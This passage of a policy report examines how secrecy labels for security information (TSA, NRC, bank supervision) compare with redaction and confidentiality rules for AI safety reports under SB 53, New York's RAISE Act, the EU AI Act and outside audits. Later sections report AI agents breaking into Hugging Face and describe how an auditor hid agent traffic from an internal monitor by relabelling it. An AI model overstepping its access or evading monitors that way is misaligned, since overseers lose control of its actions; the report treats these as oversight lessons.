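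TSA issued a single SSI handbook in 2012, gave all staff online training and set up a system for reporting breaches. The committee called these significant improvements but noted that political appointees could still bypass the SSI office, which TSA had moved several times within its hierarchy. Colsky called it "a throwaway office", while TSA said the latest move had put the office alongside the staff who managed classified information.

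### The inspector general's dispute with TSA

Inspectors general oversee federal agencies from within and also report to Congress. In July 2014 John Roth, the homeland security inspector general, sent the department a draft audit of computer security at New York's Kennedy airport. Most of the problems were hazardous conditions in computer rooms and missing fire protection, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015). The auditors had also photographed TSA equipment in a corridor that the public could enter through unsecured doors. TSA's SSI office marked that photograph and several other passages as SSI.

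Roth's objections appear in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls for DHS Information Systems at John F. Kennedy* (2015). The department had approved earlier audits of the Dallas and Atlanta airports for publication with similar wording and tables. Within the Kennedy audit, the SSI office also marked the tables of unrepaired software flaws at TSA and the customs agency as SSI, but not the equivalent table for the immigration agency.

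TSA maintained that all of the marked information was too sensitive to release. There is a reasonable argument for that, because knowing about a weakness in Dallas doesn't tell an attacker that Kennedy has it too. But the same argument would also have justified marking the table that the SSI office left unmarked, and Roth's computer security experts thought the descriptions were too general to endanger anyone.

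Roth wrote to TSA's head in November and again in December but got no reply until January 2015, when the SSI office, which had applied the labels, wrote back to confirm its own decision. The department's policy gives TSA's head the final say on such challenges, so nobody outside TSA decides them. Roth published the redacted audit with his objections attached and sent the full text to committees in Congress.

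The dispute resumed in 2016 over a summary of several airport audits. TSA redacted six pieces of information that earlier audits had made public, according to MeriTalk. When Roth objected, TSA agreed that weaknesses more than three years old did not need to be redacted, and it withdrew some but not all of its redactions. Anyone could already read about the more recent weaknesses in the earlier audits, although TSA had some reason to treat them differently because they were more likely to be unrepaired.

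Roth (2017) told Congress in *Transparency at TSA* that TSA once asked him to remove a statement that passengers in the faster screening lanes could keep their shoes and belts on. The agency relented when his staff showed it the same information on TSA's own website. HSToday reported that a later review by the inspector general's office concluded that TSA could still improve how it identified and redacted SSI.

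Secrecy can also delay repairs even when the label is justified. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified audit in which undercover investigators tried to get simulated weapons past airport screeners. The results raised serious concerns, but five months later the inspector general's office was still waiting for a response. Disclosing the audit's date and the lack of a response would have put some pressure on officials without helping an attacker, although publishing the methods would have been reckless.

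### The dams upstream of nuclear plants

In July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, NRC engineers finished a study of American reactors that lie downstream of dams. In the study, *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding*, Perkins, Bensi and colleagues concluded that if a dam failed, the resulting flood could disable a plant's essential safety systems, according to The Hill's *Nuclear engineer accuses regulators of safety cover-up*.

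The NRC removed large parts of the study before releasing it in March 2012. The agency said it did this to protect infrastructure that could become a target (Claims Journal, 2012). In September the study's lead author, Richard Perkins, complained to the NRC's inspector general in a letter quoted by Truthout. He alleged that the agency had "intentionally mischaracterized" safety findings as security information to hide them from the public. He suggested that the NRC wanted to avoid embarrassment over having long known about the danger without acting properly.

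In a letter to the agency, now on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, a colleague supported Perkins and objected to the label "Security-Related Information". This label is looser than Safeguards Information and lacks its harm test.

The full study then leaked. HuffPost reported that the NRC had withheld its estimate of how likely the dam above the Oconee plant in South Carolina was to fail over the next 22 years. A failure was far more likely than a meltdown caused by a tsunami had been at Fukushima. Duke Energy, which runs Oconee, said that the plant was safe and that the company had taken steps to reduce the flood risk.

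An attacker might learn something from an estimate of how high the water would rise if somebody destroyed the dam. The odds of an accidental failure are much less useful for an attack and much more useful to people living nearby. The NRC could have published the odds and withheld the flood levels.

Later reviews did not settle whether the NRC had acted in bad faith. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, sent the president an NRC report on a related complaint by Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer. Criscione had said that the agency failed to make Oconee and 18 other plants protect themselves properly against dam failures. The NRC investigated itself and found that it had acted appropriately. That finding did not resolve Perkins's complaint, which was about the reasons for the redactions.

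When the NRC rereleased the study, it kept the original redactions and cited FERC's rules on critical energy infrastructure. The redacted text may well pass FERC's easy test. But passing it wouldn't show why officials withheld the text in 2012, since they could have had a valid security reason and also been glad to avoid embarrassment.

### Robert MacLean's disclosure

In July 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal in Nevada, received a text message on his work phone. It said no marshals would be on overnight flights until 9 August, which would save on hotel rooms, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The government had recently warned of a possible hijacking plot. MacLean complained to his supervisor and to the inspector general without success, and then told a reporter. After members of Congress also criticized the plan, the department dropped it and called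 it a mistake.

TSA identified MacLean after he appeared in disguise on television in 2004 to criticise the marshals' dress code. It fired him for disclosing SSI, even though the message was not labelled SSI (Justia, *MacLean v. Dep't of Homeland Sec*, 2013). In 2006 TSA issued an order declaring the message's contents SSI.

MacLean argued that the order was retroactive, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2008) upheld it. TSA had a fair legal point, because its rules already protected details of air marshal deployments, whether or not anyone had marked the message. But an employee who receives an unmarked text message on an ordinary phone may not realise the message is protected. Roth later told Congress that TSA had labelled information years after its disclosure "to punish whistleblowers".

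MacLean had more success challenging his dismissal. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who reveal a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that TSA's regulation counted as such a law.

In January 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) identifies two holdings. First, a regulation is not a "law" under the exception. The Act mentions a "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere, so Congress apparently meant something narrower by "law" alone. Justia's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) explains that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. Second, the statute behind SSI did not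 itself forbid the disclosure and only required TSA to "prescribe regulations".

The government warned the U.S. Supreme Court that any of TSA's 60,000 employees could now override the agency's judgement about what was safe to publish. Chief Justice Roberts accepted the concern as legitimate but wrote that Congress or the president would have to address it. Congress could pass a specific statutory prohibition, and the president could issue an executive order requiring secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. The ruling therefore gives no general permission to reveal security information, and it left TSA's order about the text message in place.

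### Black boxes that hid nothing

TSA has also failed to protect information that it had correctly decided to withhold. In March 2009 it posted a manual for airport screening managers on a public contracting website. Black boxes covered the sensitive passages, but anyone could read the text beneath them by copying it into another document. The passages included settings for metal detectors and pictures of official identity cards. A travel blogger noticed the error in December.

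TSA said the version was out of date and had never been issued to its workforce. That reduced the harm but didn't remove it, since identity cards and detector settings don't necessarily change with each edition. In its report on the breach, the DHS Office of Inspector General distinguished between a "visually redacted" document and a redacted one. The SSI office already had the careful review process that satisfied GAO, but choosing the right words to hide doesn't protect them if the final file still contains them. A developer should delete the withheld text from its public summary, search the finished file for it, and have someone who didn't make the redactions try to recover it.

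### Which checks caught a problem

| Check | What happened in these cases |
|---|---|
| Named designators | The SSI rules did not require documents to name one, so this check was missing. |
| Reasons in writing | TSA's leaders often skipped this step. The missing memos helped Congress show that they had bypassed the SSI office. |
| Expiry dates | In 2016 TSA conceded that it need not redact weaknesses more than three years old. |
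| Inspectors general | Roth exposed inconsistent redactions but could not remove them. MacLean's complaint to an earlier inspector general achieved nothing. |
| Court review | The Supreme Court protected MacLean, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the label on his message. |
| Access for legislators | Members of Congress prompted GAO's audit, exposed the blurring of the Chaffetz video and received the full Kennedy audit. |
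| Whistleblowers | MacLean got a dangerous plan reversed. Colsky and Perkins drew attention to labels that they thought were improper. |

Inspectors general, legislators and whistleblowers caught the most misuse. They had all seen protected information and could take a complaint outside the office that had labelled the information. The paperwork rules were less effective by themselves, but they gave these people something to check the agency's conduct against. For example, Roth could compare TSA's redactions with what it had previously allowed, and Congress could ask for memos that should have existed.

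None of these people could order TSA to remove a label. Roth waited eight weeks for an answer to his first challenge, and it came from the office he was challenging. An AI law could send such disputes to someone outside both the developer and the agency that holds the report. The text would become public unless the developer or agency gave a specific reason for withholding it by a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

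### What an AI company's employee may reveal

The Act that protected MacLean covers federal employees, so it would protect a government tester of AI models but not an engineer at an AI company. If an engineer at the company with the 3,000-word filter knew in June that the repair promised for March still hadn't happened, her protection would depend on where she worked, whom she told and whether the delay broke a law.

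California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

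If she meets that test, the company can't use a nondisclosure agreement to stop her or punish her for speaking. She can therefore give the attorney general the full technical details, including the number 3,000. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. But the Act's special protections don't cover an outside red-teamer working under contract, an employee in an unrelated job who discovers the flaw by accident, or disclosures to a newspaper.

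The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect more people, covering contractors as well as employees. It would also add members of Congress to the list of permitted recipients. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The last category matters because AI has few safety laws, so a company can do something dangerous without doing anything illegal. It could cover the unrepaired filter even if no law required the company to fix it.

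A 2016 federal law protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law doesn't help much when the company has merely been careless.

Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive, which sometimes protects people who go to the press, has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee can go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She is protected from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement only if she reasonably thought what she revealed was necessary to expose the breach. Revealing the number 3,000 would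 probably fail that test, because she could expose the delay without it.

If Congress created a protective label for AI safeguard reports, it would have to decide how the label affected these rights. A statute that specifically prohibited disclosure could fall within the exception that did not apply to MacLean, and a government tester would then lose protection for going to the press. The tester could still go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, but MacLean's complaint to an inspector general achieved nothing. Congress could prohibit disclosing the method while protecting an employee who told a reporter that a serious weakness was three months overdue for repair. Congress should also have employees judged by what they could reasonably have known when they spoke, so that nobody could lose their job over a label an agency applied three years later.

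## What do AI laws and company policies already keep confidential?

California's and New York's AI laws let developers redact sensitive text from documents they must publish, and exempt some of the material developers send to the state from public-records requests. Neither state has created a protective label for AI safeguard reports like the ones for nuclear and aviation security. The European Union gives officials confidential access to more information.

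### Redactions in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a shorter transparency report with each new model.

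The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

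Under SB 53, a developer could redact the invented sentence from the start about the 3,000-word filter on public-safety grounds, and the one about cutting the filter's running costs as a trade secret. The third sentence, about managers refusing a second round of red-teaming, fits none of the law's grounds for redaction. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid redactions that only avoid embarrassment, but it allows redactions only on the grounds it lists, so it should rule them out anyway.

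The duty to give reasons is useful, but the Act sets no minimum level of detail. A company might give the same vague reason, "Removed for public safety", for every redaction, whereas a good note on the filter might read, "We have removed a technical limit of the output filter, which users could exploit until we repair it."

The transparency report has a bigger loophole, because it only has to contain "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. Leaving a fact out of a summary is not a redaction, so a developer could omit the refused second round without marking the omission or having a lawful ground for it. The redaction rule therefore matters most for the framework, which describes general procedures and contains fewer secrets. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for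 these disclosures".

Even in a summary, SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would probably break this rule if it knew about the 3,000-word limit and wrote that testers had found no serious weakness. It might not break the rule if it only left out how many rounds of testing it had run.

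Nobody routinely checks the redactions. The developer keeps the unredacted text and doesn't have to send it to the state. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could presumably demand the text during an investigation, but would need some reason to open one, and the best reason may be in the redacted text. An employee protected by the Act's whistleblower clauses might be the most likely source of a tip.

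A redaction also has no end date. The developer could keep the passage on the 3,000-word limit blacked out for years after fixing the filter. After five years it could delete the original, and then nobody could find out whether the redaction was justified.

### What developers tell California in confidence

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models, such as their engineers running an unreleased model to write code. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

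These summaries may cover a company's most dangerous models. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for a test.

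An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. According to the Assembly committee, legislators changed this to confidential summaries and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The Office of Emergency Services may give access only to staff with "a specific need to know". SB 53 also exempts the internal-use summaries, reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from whistleblowing employees from California's Public Records Act. The exemption has no harm test and no expiry date. It covers a whole summary even if its only new information is that the developer ran an assessment and found little. The chemical security rules also protected whole documents regardless of what each part contained.

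California's constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits access to public records. For this law, they argued that publishing the records could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That is surely true of some of the records, but it justifies withholding only the dangerous passages. Portion marking would have allowed the office to release the rest.

From January 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The Act does not require such a report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may learn nothing from them.

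The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, although it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

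Officials would receive reports of more incidents under a wider definition. But unless legislators also changed the exemption, every extra report would be closed to public-records requests, even if the company had already dealt with the incident.

### Can the state verify what it is told?

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which mainly gives advice on implementing SB 53 rather than assessing the law's first year. It describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

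The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but finds its approach to verification underdeveloped. It says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects more bluntly that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance.

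The confidentiality rules are part of this problem, because state officials can verify only what they can read, and SB 53 gives them a summary while the full text stays with the developer. In effect, the Act treats officials much like the public, except that they get one extra summary and can't repeat what is in it. That seems backwards, since the main danger with this information is that strangers might read it.

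California may soon change this. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for independent safety testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state is also fast-tracking two recent laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. Verifiers would be of little use if they saw only the redacted framework, so the state will have to decide what they may read, keep and disclose.

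### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the duties to give reasons for redactions and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

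The version of the RAISE Act that New York enacted in December 2025 would have given officials more information than the amended law does. Developers would have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit. The amendment repealed both duties before they took effect.

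Regulation could restore some of this. The amended Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The office could presumably ask for unredacted copies, though that power isn't explicit in the Act.

Developers will send this New York office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as in California. New York's limit on who can see the summaries is worded more loosely, allowing access to staff who are "authorized to know the information". An official could be authorised because of their job title, whereas California's "specific need to know" should require a reason connected with a particular task.

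The New York text also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments from the state's Freedom of Information Law if developers made them "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to submit the summaries is in the next section, 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators evidently intended, because the Act has developers submit the summaries "confidentially". Still, correcting the number before the first summaries arrive would be easier than litigating over it afterwards.

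### Sharing reports between states

The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". California's law expressly permits sharing incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government and others, but does not mention internal-use summaries. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so at least one more state has reason to want the same information.

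Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential AI reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This fits New York well because the office that will receive them is part of the department that supervises the state's banks. New York could do this without new legislation, and without building a system from scratch as the chemical security programme did.

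New York exempts a transferred report from its own records law, but that exemption doesn't apply in other states. If New York sent a summary to a state with no AI confidentiality rule, a journalist there could request it, and officials would need a general exemption for trade secrets or security to withhold it. Congress solved this problem for the power grid by forbidding state authorities to release protected information. Without a similar federal law for AI, New York could require a written promise of confidentiality before sharing anything, but the promise wouldn't override the receiving state's law.

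A single breach of a shared platform could also expose several developers' summaries. Summaries should be less useful to an attacker than full reports, so the convenience may be worth the risk, but later adding descriptions of unfixed weaknesses to the same system would be unwise.

### How bank supervisors protect their findings

Financial regulators have long kept companies' weaknesses secret. A bank examiner reads loan files, interviews managers and grades the bank from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The bank receives the grade and the examiner's criticisms but can't reveal them to its investors or customers.

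Supervisors call this material confidential supervisory information. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, an examination report remains the Fed's property even in the bank's own files. The bank may show it to directors and employees who need it for their work, and to outside lawyers and auditors on certain conditions. The secrecy applies to the supervisor's findings, not the underlying facts, so a bank can still publish its own figures for bad loans.

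FOIA's Exemption 8 separately covers anything contained in or related to examination reports on financial institutions. The exemption has no harm test of its own, but under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold records only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. New York's banking law also makes examination reports confidential unless the head of the Department of Financial Services decides that publication would serve justice and the public advantage. The RAISE Act is in a different part of New York's statutes, so an AI summary would not get the banking law's protection merely because the same department holds it.

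Federal law also encourages banks to be candid by letting them give supervisors legally privileged documents while keeping the privilege against everyone else. AI developers may want the same protection, since company lawyers probably help write many internal risk assessments. The public would lose little, because outsiders could not have obtained those documents anyway.

The case for blanket secrecy is stronger for banks than for AI. News that a bank is weak can make depositors withdraw their money at once, which can destroy a bank that might have recovered. If customers left an AI developer because its filter was bad, the developer would lose revenue, but nobody would be in more danger. The public also gets much other information about banks. Banks file standardised accounts every quarter, supervisors publish most formal enforcement orders, and the Fed publishes named stress-test results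 for the largest banks.

Even so, secrecy about banks has drawbacks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after a run by depositors, many of whom held more than federal insurance covered. The next month, the Fed disclosed in a review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Fed could publish the findings only because the bank had already failed and disclosure could no longer harm it. Publishing them earlier might have set off the run sooner, but it might also have pushed the managers to fix the problems while they still could.

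An AI regulator that adopted the banks' platform should therefore be cautious about also adopting their default on confidentiality. It could keep the technical findings secret and still publish a grade for each developer, which is roughly the reverse of what bank supervisors do.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act protects confidentiality mainly by restricting what officials may do with information they receive. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national regulators and anyone else who applies the Act to "respect the confidentiality of information and data" they obtain in their work. The interests they must protect include trade secrets and source code, inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*).

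Confidentiality is partly meant to make companies willing to share information. Recital 167, an explanatory passage at the start of the EU AI Act, connects it with "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

Article 78 also lets officials request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The American chemical security programme still had files on half a million people when an intruder got into its systems, six months after its authority lapsed. A firm duty to delete might have reduced the damage, although officials can usually find a reason to keep a file.

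Despite the Act, the EU's public-access law still lets anyone request a document that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or a company's commercial interests, but an overriding public interest in disclosure overrides only the commercial ground. This distinction makes sense for safeguard reports because it protects a working attack method more firmly than a trade secret.

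The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* details what developers hand over. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) matters only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

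A developer that follows the code writes a Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. The report explains the developer's risk assessments and safeguards, and why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office the full report, except for anything that national security law requires it to leave out. An American developer might therefore have to withhold from the office parts of its tests of a model for nuclear-weapons risks.

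The code calls for publishing only a summarised version of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. People can disagree about when that is. The developer may remove text that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's rule is better than the code on this point, because the code does not require the developer to mark or explain the gaps.

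Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the wider pattern, in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. Its great advantage is that the AI Office can compare the full version with the public summary and see what the developer left out. If the summary of our invented report omitted the 3,000-word limit, the AI Office could still ask when the repair was due, whereas officials in Sacramento would not know to ask.

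### Developers' own policies

Company policies cover documents that no law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows redaction on open-ended grounds, which are broader than those in SB 53. SB 53 allows redaction only on listed grounds, which include protecting trade secrets but not intellectual property in general.

Which redaction standard applies depends on why the developer published the document. SB 53's rule covers documents developers publish to comply with the Act, such as the framework and the transparency report. Anthropic's much longer risk reports mostly go beyond what the Act requires, so the company can probably redact them under its own looser rule. In the footnotes of its February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic justifies cuts on public-safety grounds but doesn't describe the character of the missing text, though SB 53 would normally require it to.

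OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing test results and information about safeguards for major releases, but allows it to redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can ask for a summary of the results, with limits on highly sensitive information. Giving staff this right is a good idea because they are best placed to notice when a public summary leaves out something important. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so these terms may not last.

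Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. It may give them test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. This commitment is weaker than the EU code's because the company decides whether the risk is serious enough to report and what to include.

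Under all three policies, the developer decides what the public may read. Anthropic has gone furthest in showing redacted material to an outsider, by giving METR a fuller version of part of one report. None of the three policies sets a date by which the company must review an old redaction.

### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give federal officials much more access to frontier models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

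The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would create different secrecy problems. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would presumably want the full safeguard report in its own files. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could read the report's most dangerous pages without taking copies away.

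Any report a developer filed with the Commerce Department would be open to FOIA requests, and California's exemption would not protect the federal copy. To protect safety details properly, Congress would need to write an Exemption 3 protection into the law. That protection would also need to cover the evaluators' notes, which could describe a weakness as clearly as the developer's report.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer might therefore publish one version of its report for California and New York and file others with federal and EU regulators, each with different redactions. Someone who obtained two versions could compare them and recover text that one regulator had let the developer remove.

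### The rules compared

| Rule | Who designates | Who checks | Reasons required? | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: redactions | Developer | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Yes, as far as is safe | No date; developer keeps the original for five years |
| SB 53: internal-use summaries | The statute, for the whole document | Nobody | No | No date |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
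| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The statute, by type of interest | Officials, then the EU or national courts | Only if officials refuse a request for access | No date; officials delete data they no longer need |
| EU code: public summaries | Developer | AI Office, which has the full report | No | No date |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic | An outside reviewer, for some reports | It must mark the gaps | No date |
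| Bank examination findings | Supervisor | Courts, with little room to overrule | No | When the supervisor chooses |

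## Who outside the companies can read the full version now?

Almost every outsider who reads a developer's unpublished safety evidence does so at the developer's invitation, under a contract that sets out what the outsider may see and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers have a lot of influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

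Many outsiders only test a model over the internet, sometimes with its filters switched off. A good tester might discover by trial and error that the output filter in the invented example reads only the last 3,000 words of a conversation. But the tester would need access to internal documents or staff to learn that the developer knew about the limit and had promised to fix it by March.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

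In early 2026, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR unpublished evidence about the AI agents they use in their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read its raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working out an answer. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it very robust.

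METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. This was progress, because some earlier contracts had required METR to submit reports for approval.

The companies still had a good deal of control. Any of them could have left for any reason before approving its own information, without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

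A company could also remove or anonymise any unpublished fact about itself. METR marked a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a mark. California's redaction rule is stricter because it requires developers to describe and justify their cuts.

METR openly explained that it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These choices are understandable, and the four companies might not have joined on harsher terms, but an inspector with a legal right of entry could object without risking future access.

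### Reviews of single companies

METR has also reviewed individual companies and models, and has sometimes told readers what kind of text is missing. In an online comment, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had cut from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that was not meant as formal oversight.

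According to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. In its later review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR counted the hidden passages. A count is more useful than a general assurance because readers can compare it with the gaps in the published text.

Reviewing a developer's own report is a narrower job than METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument can find mistakes in it but may never think to ask about a risk the developer left out.

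### Reviewers inside the company

Outside reviewers have twice worked in a developer's offices with some of the access an employee has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic hid it from the monitor. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

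The second visit followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions from earlier drafts. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

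Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised evaluators access similar to that of employees.

Both visits were about how a company controls its own agents, not how it stops customers from misusing a model. But the same arrangement would work for the most dangerous pages of a safeguard report, because they would never have to leave the company's systems.

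### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each audit justifies. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk, including misuse. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; an overview of the safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
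| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Unredacted safety arguments, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

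An AAL-1 auditor would mostly rely on what the company said about the 3,000-word filter and might never notice the limit. An AAL-2 auditor could read the developer's full argument for the filter and test it. An AAL-3 auditor would still be there in March to see whether the company made the repair, and an AAL-4 auditor would also check that the company hadn't faked the repair.

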